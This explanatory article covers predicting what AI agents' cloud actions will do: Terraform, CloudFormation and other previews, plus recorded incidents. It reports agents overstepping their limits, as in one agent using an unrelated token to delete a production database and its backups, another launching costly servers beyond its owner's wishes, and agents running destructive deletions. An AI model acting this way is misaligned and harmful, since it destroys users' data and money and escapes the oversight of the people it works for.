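# Predicting what an AI agent's action will do to infrastructure before it runs

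## How an agent's action changes infrastructure, and what has to be predicted

Many companies that run software over the internet rent machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which owns the data centres. Customers send requests to create, change and delete servers, databases and networks, and the provider carries out each valid request within seconds or minutes and charges for it. For most of the cloud's history, people, or scripts they had written, sent these requests. AI agents now send them too, often with nobody checking each one, and in 2025 and 2026 some of those requests led to outages and unexpected bills.

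Predicting an action's effects means working out, before the request is sent, what the infrastructure will look like afterwards, what else will stop working and how much the action will cost. Some of this can be looked up or calculated with simple arithmetic, but some depends on facts the agent cannot see or on what other people do next.

### From text to a change in the account

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running actions through tools, step by step. The model by itself only produces text. A program around it supplies a list of tools, such as "run a shell command" or "send a request to the cloud provider", and the inputs each one takes. In a tool call, the model outputs a correctly formatted request for a tool, and the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AWS describes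 as an open standard for finding available tools, calling them with structured inputs and receiving structured outputs.

In the cloud, a tool call usually ends at an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the provider's computers accept, such as "create a server of this size in this network." The task is to predict the effects of each action, meaning one command or API call that an agent sends to a real system.

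Agents can take a very wide range of actions. AWS (2026) announced in May that agents could call any of its APIs through a single tool, call_aws. AWS says the tool covers more than 15,000 operations and runs them with the user's existing credentials.

A credential, such as a password, a key, or a token that expires, proves to the provider who is making a request. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* lists several credentials that one agent may hold at once, including roles (sets of permissions) for AWS resources and keys for other companies' tools. Software on the user's side signs each request cryptographically with the credential. The provider checks the signature, looks up what that identity may do, and carries out the request if the permissions cover it. The provider checks only whether the request is permitted, so a request to delete the wrong database will pass if the credential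 allows its holder to delete databases.

An agent's credentials limit what its actions can break. For agents that run as a service, AWS recommends a separate identity with only the permissions the task needs, even when the agent works on a user's behalf. A coding agent that uses call_aws with a developer's own credentials has the same permissions as the developer.

### Agents as cloud customers

At its annual conference in December 2026, AWS presented agents as customers in their own right. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, described them to Furrier (2026) as "customers" and "the super users of the cloud today" in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*. Garman was describing who chooses and uses the services, a description that also helps AWS sell them, but a person or a company still holds the contract and owes the debt.

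Since April 2026, agents have also been able to buy services from Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications. An agent can open an account for its user, start a paid subscription, register a web address and receive a token for deploying code, though a human must accept the terms of service (Cloudflare, 2026). The payment company Stripe handles the payments and by default limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider.

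AWS also has a preview feature that gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credential, so that several programs no longer have to share one role (林, 2026, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*). One type of credential lasts an hour at most, and another lasts 12 hours unless the administrator shortens it. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but they don't prevent a mistaken action by the agent that rightly holds it. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said in a talk that "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

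Garman told Furrier that agents want their computing infrastructure "in milliseconds", and a person cannot read and approve a change in that time.

### Describing an end state or issuing commands

An agent can change infrastructure in two ways, and they differ a good deal in how much anyone can inspect beforehand.

An AI agent can change infrastructure by issuing single commands, for example to create a server, open a port or delete a disk. Each command takes effect when the provider accepts it. The agent can also use infrastructure as code, which means editing files that describe the servers, networks and databases wanted and leaving a tool such as Terraform to create or change them. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for language models, calls this approach declarative when the files state the desired end result and the tool works out the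 steps.

A file that describes the desired infrastructure and a command that changes it directly have different effects when run twice. If the file specifies two web servers, there are still two after a second run, because none were missing. A command to create one server will usually create two if it is sent twice. Agents do repeat commands, for instance when a reply gets lost.

Terraform keeps a state file, a record of which real resources it manages and what they looked like when last read. It compares the wanted configuration with that record, refreshed from the real account where possible, and works out which API calls would remove the differences. If an agent runs Terraform with an empty state file, nothing links the existing servers to the configuration, so Terraform will propose to create all of them again. If someone changes a server by hand, the recorded configuration and the real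 one no longer match, which engineers call drift.

Some tools combine the two approaches. With the AWS Cloud Development Kit, an engineer writes an ordinary program with loops and conditions. Tarasova and colleagues class this as imperative, meaning that it spells out steps. Running the program produces a template that lists the desired resources and how they relate, and engineers can test that template without deploying anything. This matters for prediction because a complete description exists before the first real change.

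Web consoles, command-line tools, programming libraries and infrastructure as code all work through calls to the provider's API (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*). The provider sees a stream of individual calls and has no record of their purpose.

By default, agents seem to prefer methods that leave less to inspect. AWS says that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use the command line rather than its infrastructure-as-code tools, and that they write permissions far broader than necessary. AWS gave no figures, and it made the claim while introducing a product meant to correct this behavior.

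### One request, from proposal to bill

For example, a small online shop might run its website on one server and one database. The owner types "add a server for this website" to an agent that has a credential for the shop's cloud account. The request passes through up to six stages: proposal, preview, gate, execution, observation and bill.

At the proposal stage, the agent reads what it can, such as the list of servers and the network settings, and drafts an action. The owner's sentence left most of the decisions open, including the new machine's size and region and whether anything should send visitors to it. In a speech that Kelly (2026) reported in *Trust and security top of mind*, Garman traces agents' flexibility to the fact that "they're instructed with intentions and goals". Because the request is so open, nobody can predict the outcome until there is a concrete action. Until that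 action runs, dropping it has almost no consequences.

A preview is a list of the changes an action would make, computed without making them. In Terraform, it is called a plan. For the shop, it should list one server to create and nothing to change or delete. If it lists the database for replacement, the proposal contains a mistake, which can be fixed before it affects the database. An agent that sends a command directly may skip the preview.

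The action must next pass a gate, which is a check made before it runs. The gate may be a person who clicks "approve" or a program that applies rules. AWS's *Relevant News for Oregon*, a feed of product notices, describes an automatic gate that AWS released in March 2026. It intercepts every request from an agent to a tool and compares it with written policies before allowing or denying it. A gate can only use the information it receives. If all it receives is "create one medium server", it cannot account for the shop's database being close to its connection limit.

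Even a valid action can fail when the provider then executes it. Li and colleagues ran six operations from three separate sessions on Azure. Two of the sessions each added a subnet, a block of addresses, to the same virtual network at the same time. Although the requests named different subnets, Azure accepted one and rejected the other because a change to that network was already in progress. Sending every request as soon as it was ready took 18.33 seconds, and five of the six succeeded. Sending them one at a time took 33.03 seconds, and all six succeeded. CloudWeaver, a coordination layer that the researchers are building, delayed only the conflicting request and completed all six in 25.55 seconds. A single trace of six operations is too small to show how often such conflicts happen, but it does show that requests that are harmless separately can conflict when they run at the same time.

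The agent then reads the provider's response and checks the result, as part of what Cloudflare calls a loop of writing, deploying and verifying. A success message for the shop means that the server exists, but the agent has to check separately whether it serves any pages. Error messages can also be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues note that the caller must infer whether the cause was an out-of-date view, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or somebody else's unfinished change.

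The bill is the last effect to appear, sometimes weeks later. If the server costs $0.10 an hour, the total is $2.40 after the first day, when someone may still be watching, about $73 after a month and $876 after a year. If the owner needed the extra server for one weekend sale and nobody told the agent to remove it, nearly all of that money is wasted.

### Notation

Let s be the state of the system before the action: every resource in the account, its settings and data, the links between resources, and the load on them. The agent sees only a part of s, which can be written o, for observation. It takes an action a, and the system moves to a new state s'. A predictor estimates s' and the cost c before a runs, and it has only o and a to work from:

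(o, a) → estimated s', estimated c

The predictor may be a program that compares files, a price calculator, a person or a language model. Suppose the shop's subnet has one free address left, and the agent has listed the servers but has not checked the addresses. From o, it correctly predicts that s' will contain two web servers. But s' also contains a full subnet, so the next attempt to add a machine there will fail.

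An agent can narrow the gap between o and s by reading more before it acts. Li and colleagues doubt that this is enough, however capable the model. They argue that better AI may plan better and recover from more failures, but it still reasons from what the system exposes, and no single party in a large organisation has a complete view of the shared account. Readings also go out of date as soon as somebody else changes something. Li and colleagues propose that the cloud's own management layer track who is doing what and reject conflicting actions, which would move part of the prediction out of the agent.

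### Four kinds of consequence

The differences between s and s' arise in more than one way, and a method that predicts one kind may miss another.

- Direct effects on the named resource: the command creates a server, and the server now exists.
- Effects on resources that depend on it or share something with it: the new server opens its own connections to the database, the database reaches its limit, and the old server starts to show errors.
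- Costs that build up over time: the server runs on after the weekend sale, at $0.10 an hour.
- Responses by other people or programs: a clean-up script finds a server without the required label and deletes it.

A predictor can read most direct effects from the action itself. To predict effects on dependent resources, it also needs to know which resources rely on which, and engineers usually represent this as a graph with resources as points and dependencies as lines. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) reports that language models of the time often mishandled constraints that span the whole graph, such as the order in which resources must be created, when they treated code as flat text. Some dependencies also don't appear as lines in the graph. For example, two servers with no connection to each other may still draw on the same regional processor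 quota.

Accumulating cost calls for a forecast of duration and use, and the action often specifies neither.

If others can respond to an action, its outcome may not be settled when the agent acts. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which agent A is trying to delete a virtual machine permanently, while agent B is trying to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If B's deletion arrives first, A's deletion fails because the machine is already gone. B then creates the replacement, and A tries again and deletes it. If A's deletion arrives first, B finds the machine missing and creates a new one, so a machine exists despite A's deletion. The agents send the same commands in both cases, but the order of arrival, which neither can see in advance, determines whether a machine exists at the end.

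### Irreversible actions

A wrong prediction matters less when someone can undo the action's effects. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects using what remains afterwards, or if doing so would take an unacceptable amount of time, money or effort.

Adding the shop's server is easy to reverse by deleting it, at a loss of a few dollars. Deleting the database is harder to reverse. Infrastructure as code can recreate the database server from its description, but the description does not contain the customers' orders. The orders can be restored only from a copy that survives the deletion, so a backup that the provider removes along with the database does not help.

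The same command can therefore be reversible in one state and irreversible in another, and its wording doesn't show which. What counts as an acceptable recovery also depends on the owner. A restore that takes two days may be a nuisance for an internal archive but ruinous for a shop in the week before Christmas. Some effects also extend outside the account. If an action exposes a private file to the internet and a stranger downloads it, closing access again does not remove the stranger's copy.

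## What went wrong in recorded cases

Between December 2025 and May 2026, agents deleted two production databases, ran up a four-figure AWS bill and, according to press reports, caused a 13-hour interruption of an AWS service. The requests were valid, and the providers carried them out. The results were unexpected because the agent, or the person directing it, didn't know some fact about the system. In most cases, someone could have looked up that fact before the action ran.

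### DN42: a network scan with no limit on its cost

DN42 is a hobby network on which volunteers practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 introduced itself on the project's code-hosting site as "a friendly AI agent" and asked the administrators to register it so it could index the network. According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the agent added that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Members told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission to write code, then closed the request. The agent later submitted its own registration.

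To build an index like this, a program scans ports by sending small messages to each address and noting which services answer. DN42 members do this fairly often. Lan Tian explains that, by custom and policy, they announce the scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS. The agent set up five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 Gbps network connection, plus load balancers (which share traffic among servers) and small programs that AWS runs on demand. The stated aim was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Most DN42 members run small rented servers, and the community estimated that one such server at $5 a month could have done the whole scan.

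The agent then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, which duplicated everything in it. CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, groups the resources from one template into a named "stack". A repeat run on the same stack should have added nothing, so the agent probably used a new stack name each time, which creates another full set of servers.

While the agent ran, DN42 members gave it busywork. Lan Tian describes attempts to make it waste outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and a calculation of how long it would take to scan whole blocks of IPv6 addresses. The agent also built a website about how people in the chat channel behaved, and there was a scheme that gave each member's network a colour and a "happiness level". Members also tried tarpits on it, websites that generate endless text to keep an automated reader occupied. Some of this may have added to the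 bill.

The equipment was badly suited to scanning the IPv6 range. The block fd00::/8 contains 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36. A 20-gigabit connection can send roughly 30 million of the smallest possible packets per second, so a complete scan would take more than 10^21 years. Adding servers would not make that feasible. A scanner has to start from a list of addresses in use, and for a hobby network that list is short.

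The operator stopped the agent after about 24 hours, on noticing a $6,531.30 charge to the card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The only sources for all of this are Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements. Logan Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the original request and the operator's email about the bill are either behind a sign-in or missing from the public archive. One DN42 member suspected a scam on the first day and thought the opening message did not read as if an agent had written it.

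If the account is right, the agent did not know how much the user was willing to spend or how much it had already committed. Before starting any server, it could have asked the user for a spending limit and worked out an hourly cost from the price list (the arithmetic is in a later section). Before each repeat, it could have listed the existing stacks and seen the earlier copies. Checking the bill would not have helped in time, because AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours.

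### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another project's website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

He wanted the new site to share a Terraform project and a private network with the existing course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate. He overruled it, and from then on a single Terraform command could affect both.

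At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, the agent generated a Terraform plan on Grigorev's new computer. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he had expected five or six. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform was working from an empty state. The high number was a warning, but he had switched off the agent's permission prompts, and the agent was already applying the plan while he wondered about it. He stopped the agent after it had created some duplicates.

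Grigorev then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it to leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and the production state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

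Some of the duplicates would not delete cleanly. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy` instead, which deletes every resource recorded in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That would have been sound advice an hour earlier, when the state file listed only the duplicates, but it now listed the course platform's resources. The command removed the platform's database, network, load balancers and other resources, along with two and a half years of homework and project submissions, and Grigorev found out when the website stopped loading.

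The restored file was old, but it described production well enough for Terraform to destroy it. Grigorev still believed Terraform was using a different file. He could have found this out at any point after the agent unpacked the archive, and most easily at the last step, because Terraform normally prints the resources it is about to destroy and waits for a "yes". His timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the wait.

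Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a snapshot (a stored copy of the database) every night at 2 a.m., but the snapshots were gone too. The event log still listed the latest one, but clicking on it led nowhere. AWS support confirmed that the request had been to delete everything. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, writes that he had not expected snapshots to disappear with their database and had never fully tested a restore. Deleting a test database and trying to restore it would have exposed the problem months earlier.

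To get a fast answer, Grigorev had to buy a higher support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS's support staff then found a snapshot that was not visible in his account, and AWS made it available 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. By the definition in the previous section, the deletion was irreversible with what Grigorev had left. The AWS snapshot made it reversible, but he did not know the snapshot existed, and nobody could have included it in a prediction that evening.

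### PocketOS: a staging task that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy for testing changes before customers see them, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Jer Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, on its own initiative, deleted a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway to fix the mismatch.

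The agent needed a token to delete a volume and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed deletion of production volumes, which Crane says he did not know. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID, which deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway recovered the data soon afterwards. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,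 says the customer got all of it back.

Several people had wrong expectations, and each could have corrected them at a different time. Crane could have learned what the token allowed when he created it, though he and Railway disagree about how easily. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one kind of operation or one environment. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the set-up screens did not make clear which to pick. Both accounts can be right, since a token limited to one project may still allow deletion within it.

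The agent could have checked the volume before deleting it. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments". That explanation fits what happened, but the model generated it afterwards from the conversation, so it is not a record of how the model chose the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of details that the chatbot supplied.

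The link between data and backups was harder to see. Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume itself, and Crane quotes a line in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A customer could easily feel safe after switching on the daily, weekly and monthly schedules described in Railway's documentation page *Backups*, which keep some copies for 89 days.

Railway also kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but erased those deleted through its API immediately. Anyone who had learned how deletion worked from the dashboard would have wrongly expected the same delay from the API. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded to the news by writing that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

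### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

The fourth case comes from inside Amazon, and the two accounts of it conflict. On 20 February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes in December and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper, in remarks that The Stack reprints, that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

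In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". The Financial Times had reported a second outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

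The accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. A role with excessive permissions explains why the deletion was possible, but not why a person or program chose to delete a working environment. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro made that choice. Amazon has also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. If so, someone either gave that authorization or had changed the default.

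Nobody has published what Kiro had read before it acted, so which fact it was missing is partly a guess. The engineer could have checked the role's permissions before starting the agent. Deleting an environment and creating it again leaves the configuration much as it was, so the action would look harmless in a comparison of the states before and after. The harm came while the environment was down. To foresee it, the agent or the engineer needed to know that customers were using the service and how long it would take to rebuild.

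### Deletions and breakages in a test

In tests, researchers choose the task and can keep a full log, which avoids one weakness of these stories. In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) gave six language models access to a simulated software company with more than 18,000 tools, most of them for Microsoft Azure. The Azure part had ten simple tasks, such as deleting a specified resource, and seven harder ones, such as repairing a broken web application. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, completed nine of the simple tasks and one of the harder ones.

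GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during the Azure tasks, which the researchers call irreversible. They mention the deletion in a single sentence in a discussion of the risks, and do not say which machine it was or what led to the mistake. The case shows little more than that this kind of mistake also occurs under test conditions.

In one task, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 worked on a small web application that logged in to its database with a secret key. The models had to forbid such keys and switch everything to a method in which the database checks the application's identity. Both turned off keys on the database and removed the stored key from the application's settings. Neither rewrote the application's code, which still used the key, so the application stopped working.

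The code was available to the models before they changed anything. GPT-5 recommended updating that code in its closing summary, so it could state the dependency by then, but it had already made the change and left the application broken.

### The facts that were missing

The table groups the failures by what the agent or its operator did not know. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS each appear twice because each lost its data for one reason and its backups for another.

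| Missing knowledge | Case | What nobody had checked | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | PocketOS | Whether the volume held production data | The volume's record at Railway |
| Outdated state | DataTalks.Club | Which state file Terraform was using | The list that Terraform prints before destroying anything |
| Hidden link between data and backup | DataTalks.Club, PocketOS | Whether the backups would survive the deletion | The provider's documentation, or a trial restore |
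| Unbounded cost | DN42 | How much the user would pay, and how many copies were already running | The user, the price list and the list of stacks |

The table omits the Kiro case and GPT-5's deleted machine because the published accounts don't give enough detail to classify them. GPT-5 may have deleted the wrong machine, or it may equally have deleted the right one when it didn't need to.

Reading more of the account would have corrected the wrong target, the wrong state file and the duplicated stacks, but in the backup row it could have made things worse. Both accounts showed recent backups, so an agent that had carefully listed them before the deletion would have concluded that the deletion was safe. The agent needed to know how the provider handles deletion, which the list of resources didn't show.

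### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Five cases are too few to show how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 public reports of AI security and operational incidents and counted 344 as verified cases of agents damaging an organisation between September 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker. The figure is best treated as a vendor's count, because Cyera sells security products for AI systems, including one called Agent Guardian, and it decided what qualified as damage and as verified.

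An impartial tally would have the same limit. The chance that an action causes harm is the number of harmful actions divided by the number of all actions, and nobody counts all actions. If agents had sent one million requests to live systems in that period, 188 failures would mean about one failure per 5,300 requests, but if they had sent ten billion, it would be about one per 53 million. The number of failures that never became public is also unknown. A rising count from one year to the next could come from worse agents, more agents or more people writing about them.

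Lists of incidents also depend on who chooses to talk. Grigorev published his mistake as a lesson for others. Crane wanted an answer from Railway and invited reporters to contact him. The Kiro case became public because Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper. Near misses and small losses, such as a forgotten server that costs $73 a month, don't make the news. If Grigorev's incident had ended when he stopped the first run, with a few duplicates to clean up, it would probably not be in any database.

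Incident entries can also preserve an early version of events. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary. It is dated 27 April and records "significant data loss", but Railway says it recovered everything.

For the same reason, lists of failures cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, Amazon would need failure rates with and without AI tools on comparable work. Failure reports are more useful for learning how systems fail. Within nine weeks, two unrelated customers of two different providers lost their backups along with their data, which is a good reason to check whether an action that destroys data could also destroy its backups, whatever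 the overall failure rate.

### The dispute over who was at fault

The people involved have blamed the agent, the person who ran it and the company that hosted the system. They tend to blame others when money or reputation is at stake.

The DN42 operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", according to chat logs that InfoQ cites from Lan Tian. Crane's case shows why a better agent may not be enough. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for a flagship model and had explicit safety rules in the project's settings, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. A better model might guess wrong less often, but it would still have held a token that could delete production.

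Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Railway's API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, and Railway kept the backups in the same place as the data. Crane argues that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", so the limits have to be in the systems that receive the request. Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), written for the database-tool company Prisma, argues more generally that such disasters are failures of tools and that people should be able to hand database work to an agent safely. Prisma sells tools of that sort, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

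Others blame the operator. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* emphasises that PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access instead of confining it to a test environment. That is a little unfair to Crane, since by his account nobody gave the agent the token for this job and he didn't know what the token could do. Railway's customers were also divided. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer called sungkhum asked whether the company would fix the weaknesses that had made the loss worse. One reply said that customers who don't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine, and another asked for tokens with narrower permissions.

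Amazon's argument that a person had set the permissions wrongly drew criticism. Gizmodo pointed out that Amazon had pushed its own staff to use Kiro over rival tools and so had reason to be defensive about it. Railway was more willing to share the blame. In its post, Abdelwahab said the agent had acted on a drifting interpretation of its task, but acknowledged that taking the easiest route had produced a token with too much access. Tom's Hardware read the post as partly admitting fault.

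Only Grigorev blames himself. He approved the command, and he says he would never have unpacked a production state file and then run `terraform destroy` if he had been working by hand. But he adds that the real problem was a process that gave the agent access to production.

Each loss required several conditions at once, so none had a single culprit. At PocketOS, the data would have stayed in place if the agent had looked up the volume, if the token had covered only web addresses, or if the API had waited 48 hours before deleting, as the dashboard did. Liability depends on the contracts and on what each party could reasonably have known. Restricting the token and delaying deletion are more dependable ways to prevent another loss, because they protect the data even when the agent guesses wrong.

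The changes people made afterwards follow this logic. Railway now delays deletions through its API by 48 hours. Amazon requires a second person to review access to production. DN42 banned the agent and decided that only real people may take part. Grigorev added deletion protection and separate backups, and he no longer lets the agent run Terraform. The agent may help prepare a plan, but he reads the plan and runs the commands himself.

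## Previews that compare the planned configuration with the current one

The Terraform plans that Alexey Grigorev now reads before every run are one kind of preview. Most infrastructure-as-code tools can produce a similar preview, usually within seconds or minutes, but it covers only what the tool has compared.

### How Terraform computes a plan

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a reference page from the company that develops Terraform, outlines the calculation. In more detail, it goes like this:

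1. Terraform reads the configuration files and gives each resource an address, such as `aws_db_instance.shop`.
2. It opens the state file, which links each address to the ID of a real resource.
3. It refreshes that record. For each ID, a plug-in called a provider asks the cloud's API for the resource's current settings.
4. It builds a dependency graph. If the web server's configuration refers to the database, Terraform draws a line between them and will create the database first. For deletions it reverses the order.
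5. It goes through the graph and compares each resource's wanted attributes with its refreshed ones.

The comparison puts every address into one of five groups:

- **Create:** the address is in the configuration but not in the state file.
- **Destroy:** the address is in the state file but no longer in the configuration.
- **No change:** it is in both, and all the attributes match.
- **Update:** some attributes differ, and the provider can change all of them on the existing resource.
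- **Replace:** at least one differing attribute is fixed once the resource exists, so Terraform has to destroy the resource and create a new one.

Terraform will therefore plan to replace the whole resource if an attribute that is fixed at creation differs, even if every other setting matches.

Terraform matches resources by address, which makes renaming risky. If an agent tidies up a file and renames a database resource from `shop` to `store`, the old address is no longer in the configuration. Terraform will then plan to destroy the existing database and create an empty one at the new address, even though nothing else about the database has changed. Engineers prevent this by adding a `moved` block that links the old address to the new one.

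### A one-word edit that replaces a database

Suppose the online shop from the first section describes its database like this:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t4g.medium"
  allocated_storage = 50
  storage_encrypted = false
}
```

A security scanner warns that the customers' data is not encrypted, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent changes `false` to `true`. Anyone who reads the edit will probably approve it. But AWS can only encrypt this kind of database when it creates it, so the plan would look roughly like this:

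```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ address           = "shop.c9x.eu-west-1..." -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (other unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The comment `# forces replacement` marks the attribute that causes the replacement, and the symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the old database before it creates the new one. The new database will be empty. The plan contains no information about the customers' orders, so the reader has to know that replacing a database resource does not copy its contents. To keep the orders, the owner could instead take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it and create the new database from that copy.

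Terraform can also write a plan as structured data, so an agent that checks for replacements can find them all with a line or two of code. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows that a replacement appears in this data as a "delete" followed by a "create", with the reason "replace_because_cannot_update".

If the agent had changed `db.t4g.medium` to `db.t4g.large`, the last line would have read "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". The data would survive, but AWS would have to restart the database on a larger machine, taking the shop offline for a few minutes. The plan would not show this interruption.

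### Four other previews

In CloudFormation, the preview is a change set. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that an ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one and does not account for drift. In November 2025, AWS added a drift-aware type that also reads the live settings (AWS, 2025).

Suppose an engineer raises a server's memory from 4 to 8 GB by hand during an outage, but the template still specifies 4. A week later, an agent edits a different setting in the template. An ordinary change set lists only the agent's edit, and running it leaves the memory at 8 GB. A drift-aware change set also lists the memory change from 8 GB back to 4, and running it applies both changes, which could bring back the outage.

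For some resource types, including managed Kafka clusters and database proxies, the change set compares against the previous template instead of the live configuration. It also compares passwords with previously recorded values because it cannot read the live ones. If another stack has attached a permission policy to one of the resources, the change set may treat the attachment as drift and remove it.

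AWS (2025) also added automatic validation, with three checks at first. AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now lists six. Two of them stop the operation: one finds invalid settings, and the other finds names that are already taken. The other four only give warnings:

- a storage bucket due for deletion still contains files
- a repository of container images due for deletion is not ready for it
- the new resources would exceed a quota
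- a new configuration recorder, which logs changes to resources, would conflict with an existing one

The quota check covers a dependency that a graph of resources would not show. However, the four warnings appear only when someone creates a change set, so an agent that updates a stack directly gets just the two blocking checks. Validation also skips many resource types, including DNS records, and AWS does not promise that a deployment that passes validation will succeed.

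Pulumi lets engineers describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. Its preview runs the program and compares the requested resources with a record of the last deployment. By default it does not read the live resources, so it misses changes made by hand unless the user asks for a refresh. Some code cannot run during the preview because it needs a value that won't exist until deployment. For example, if the program creates a DNS record for each address of a new load balancer, the preview may omit those records.

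Azure's what-if operation compares the template directly with the live resources, so it needs no state file. If a resource exists in Azure but not in the template, Azure leaves it alone in incremental deployment mode and deletes it in complete mode. What-if can list changes that won't happen, such as the removal of a setting that Azure will fill in again with its default value.

Kubernetes runs packaged programs, called containers, across a group of servers. In a server-side dry run, the user sends the real request with an added flag. The Kubernetes API server checks permissions, fills in defaults, applies the cluster's admission rules, and then discards the result. This is closer to real execution than comparing files. But most of the work in Kubernetes starts after the API server stores a request, when other programs react to it. A request for a container with 64 GB of memory can pass the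 dry run even if no machine has that much free.

| Preview | What the tool compares the new configuration with | Something it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | The state file, refreshed from the live account | A server that is not in the state file |
| CloudFormation change set, ordinary | The previous template | A setting changed by hand |
| CloudFormation change set, drift-aware | The previous template and the live settings | Drift in unsupported resource types |
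| Pulumi preview | The record of the last deployment | A setting changed by hand, unless the user asks for a refresh |
| Azure what-if | The live resources | Values that depend on resources not yet created |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The cluster's stored objects and admission rules | Whether any machine has room |

### Where previews break down

Some values don't exist until the provider carries out the action, and Terraform prints "(known after apply)" in their place. This is often harmless, as with a new server's ID. But if a firewall rule takes its permitted address from a machine that doesn't exist yet, the preview shows that Terraform will create the rule but not which address the rule will allow.

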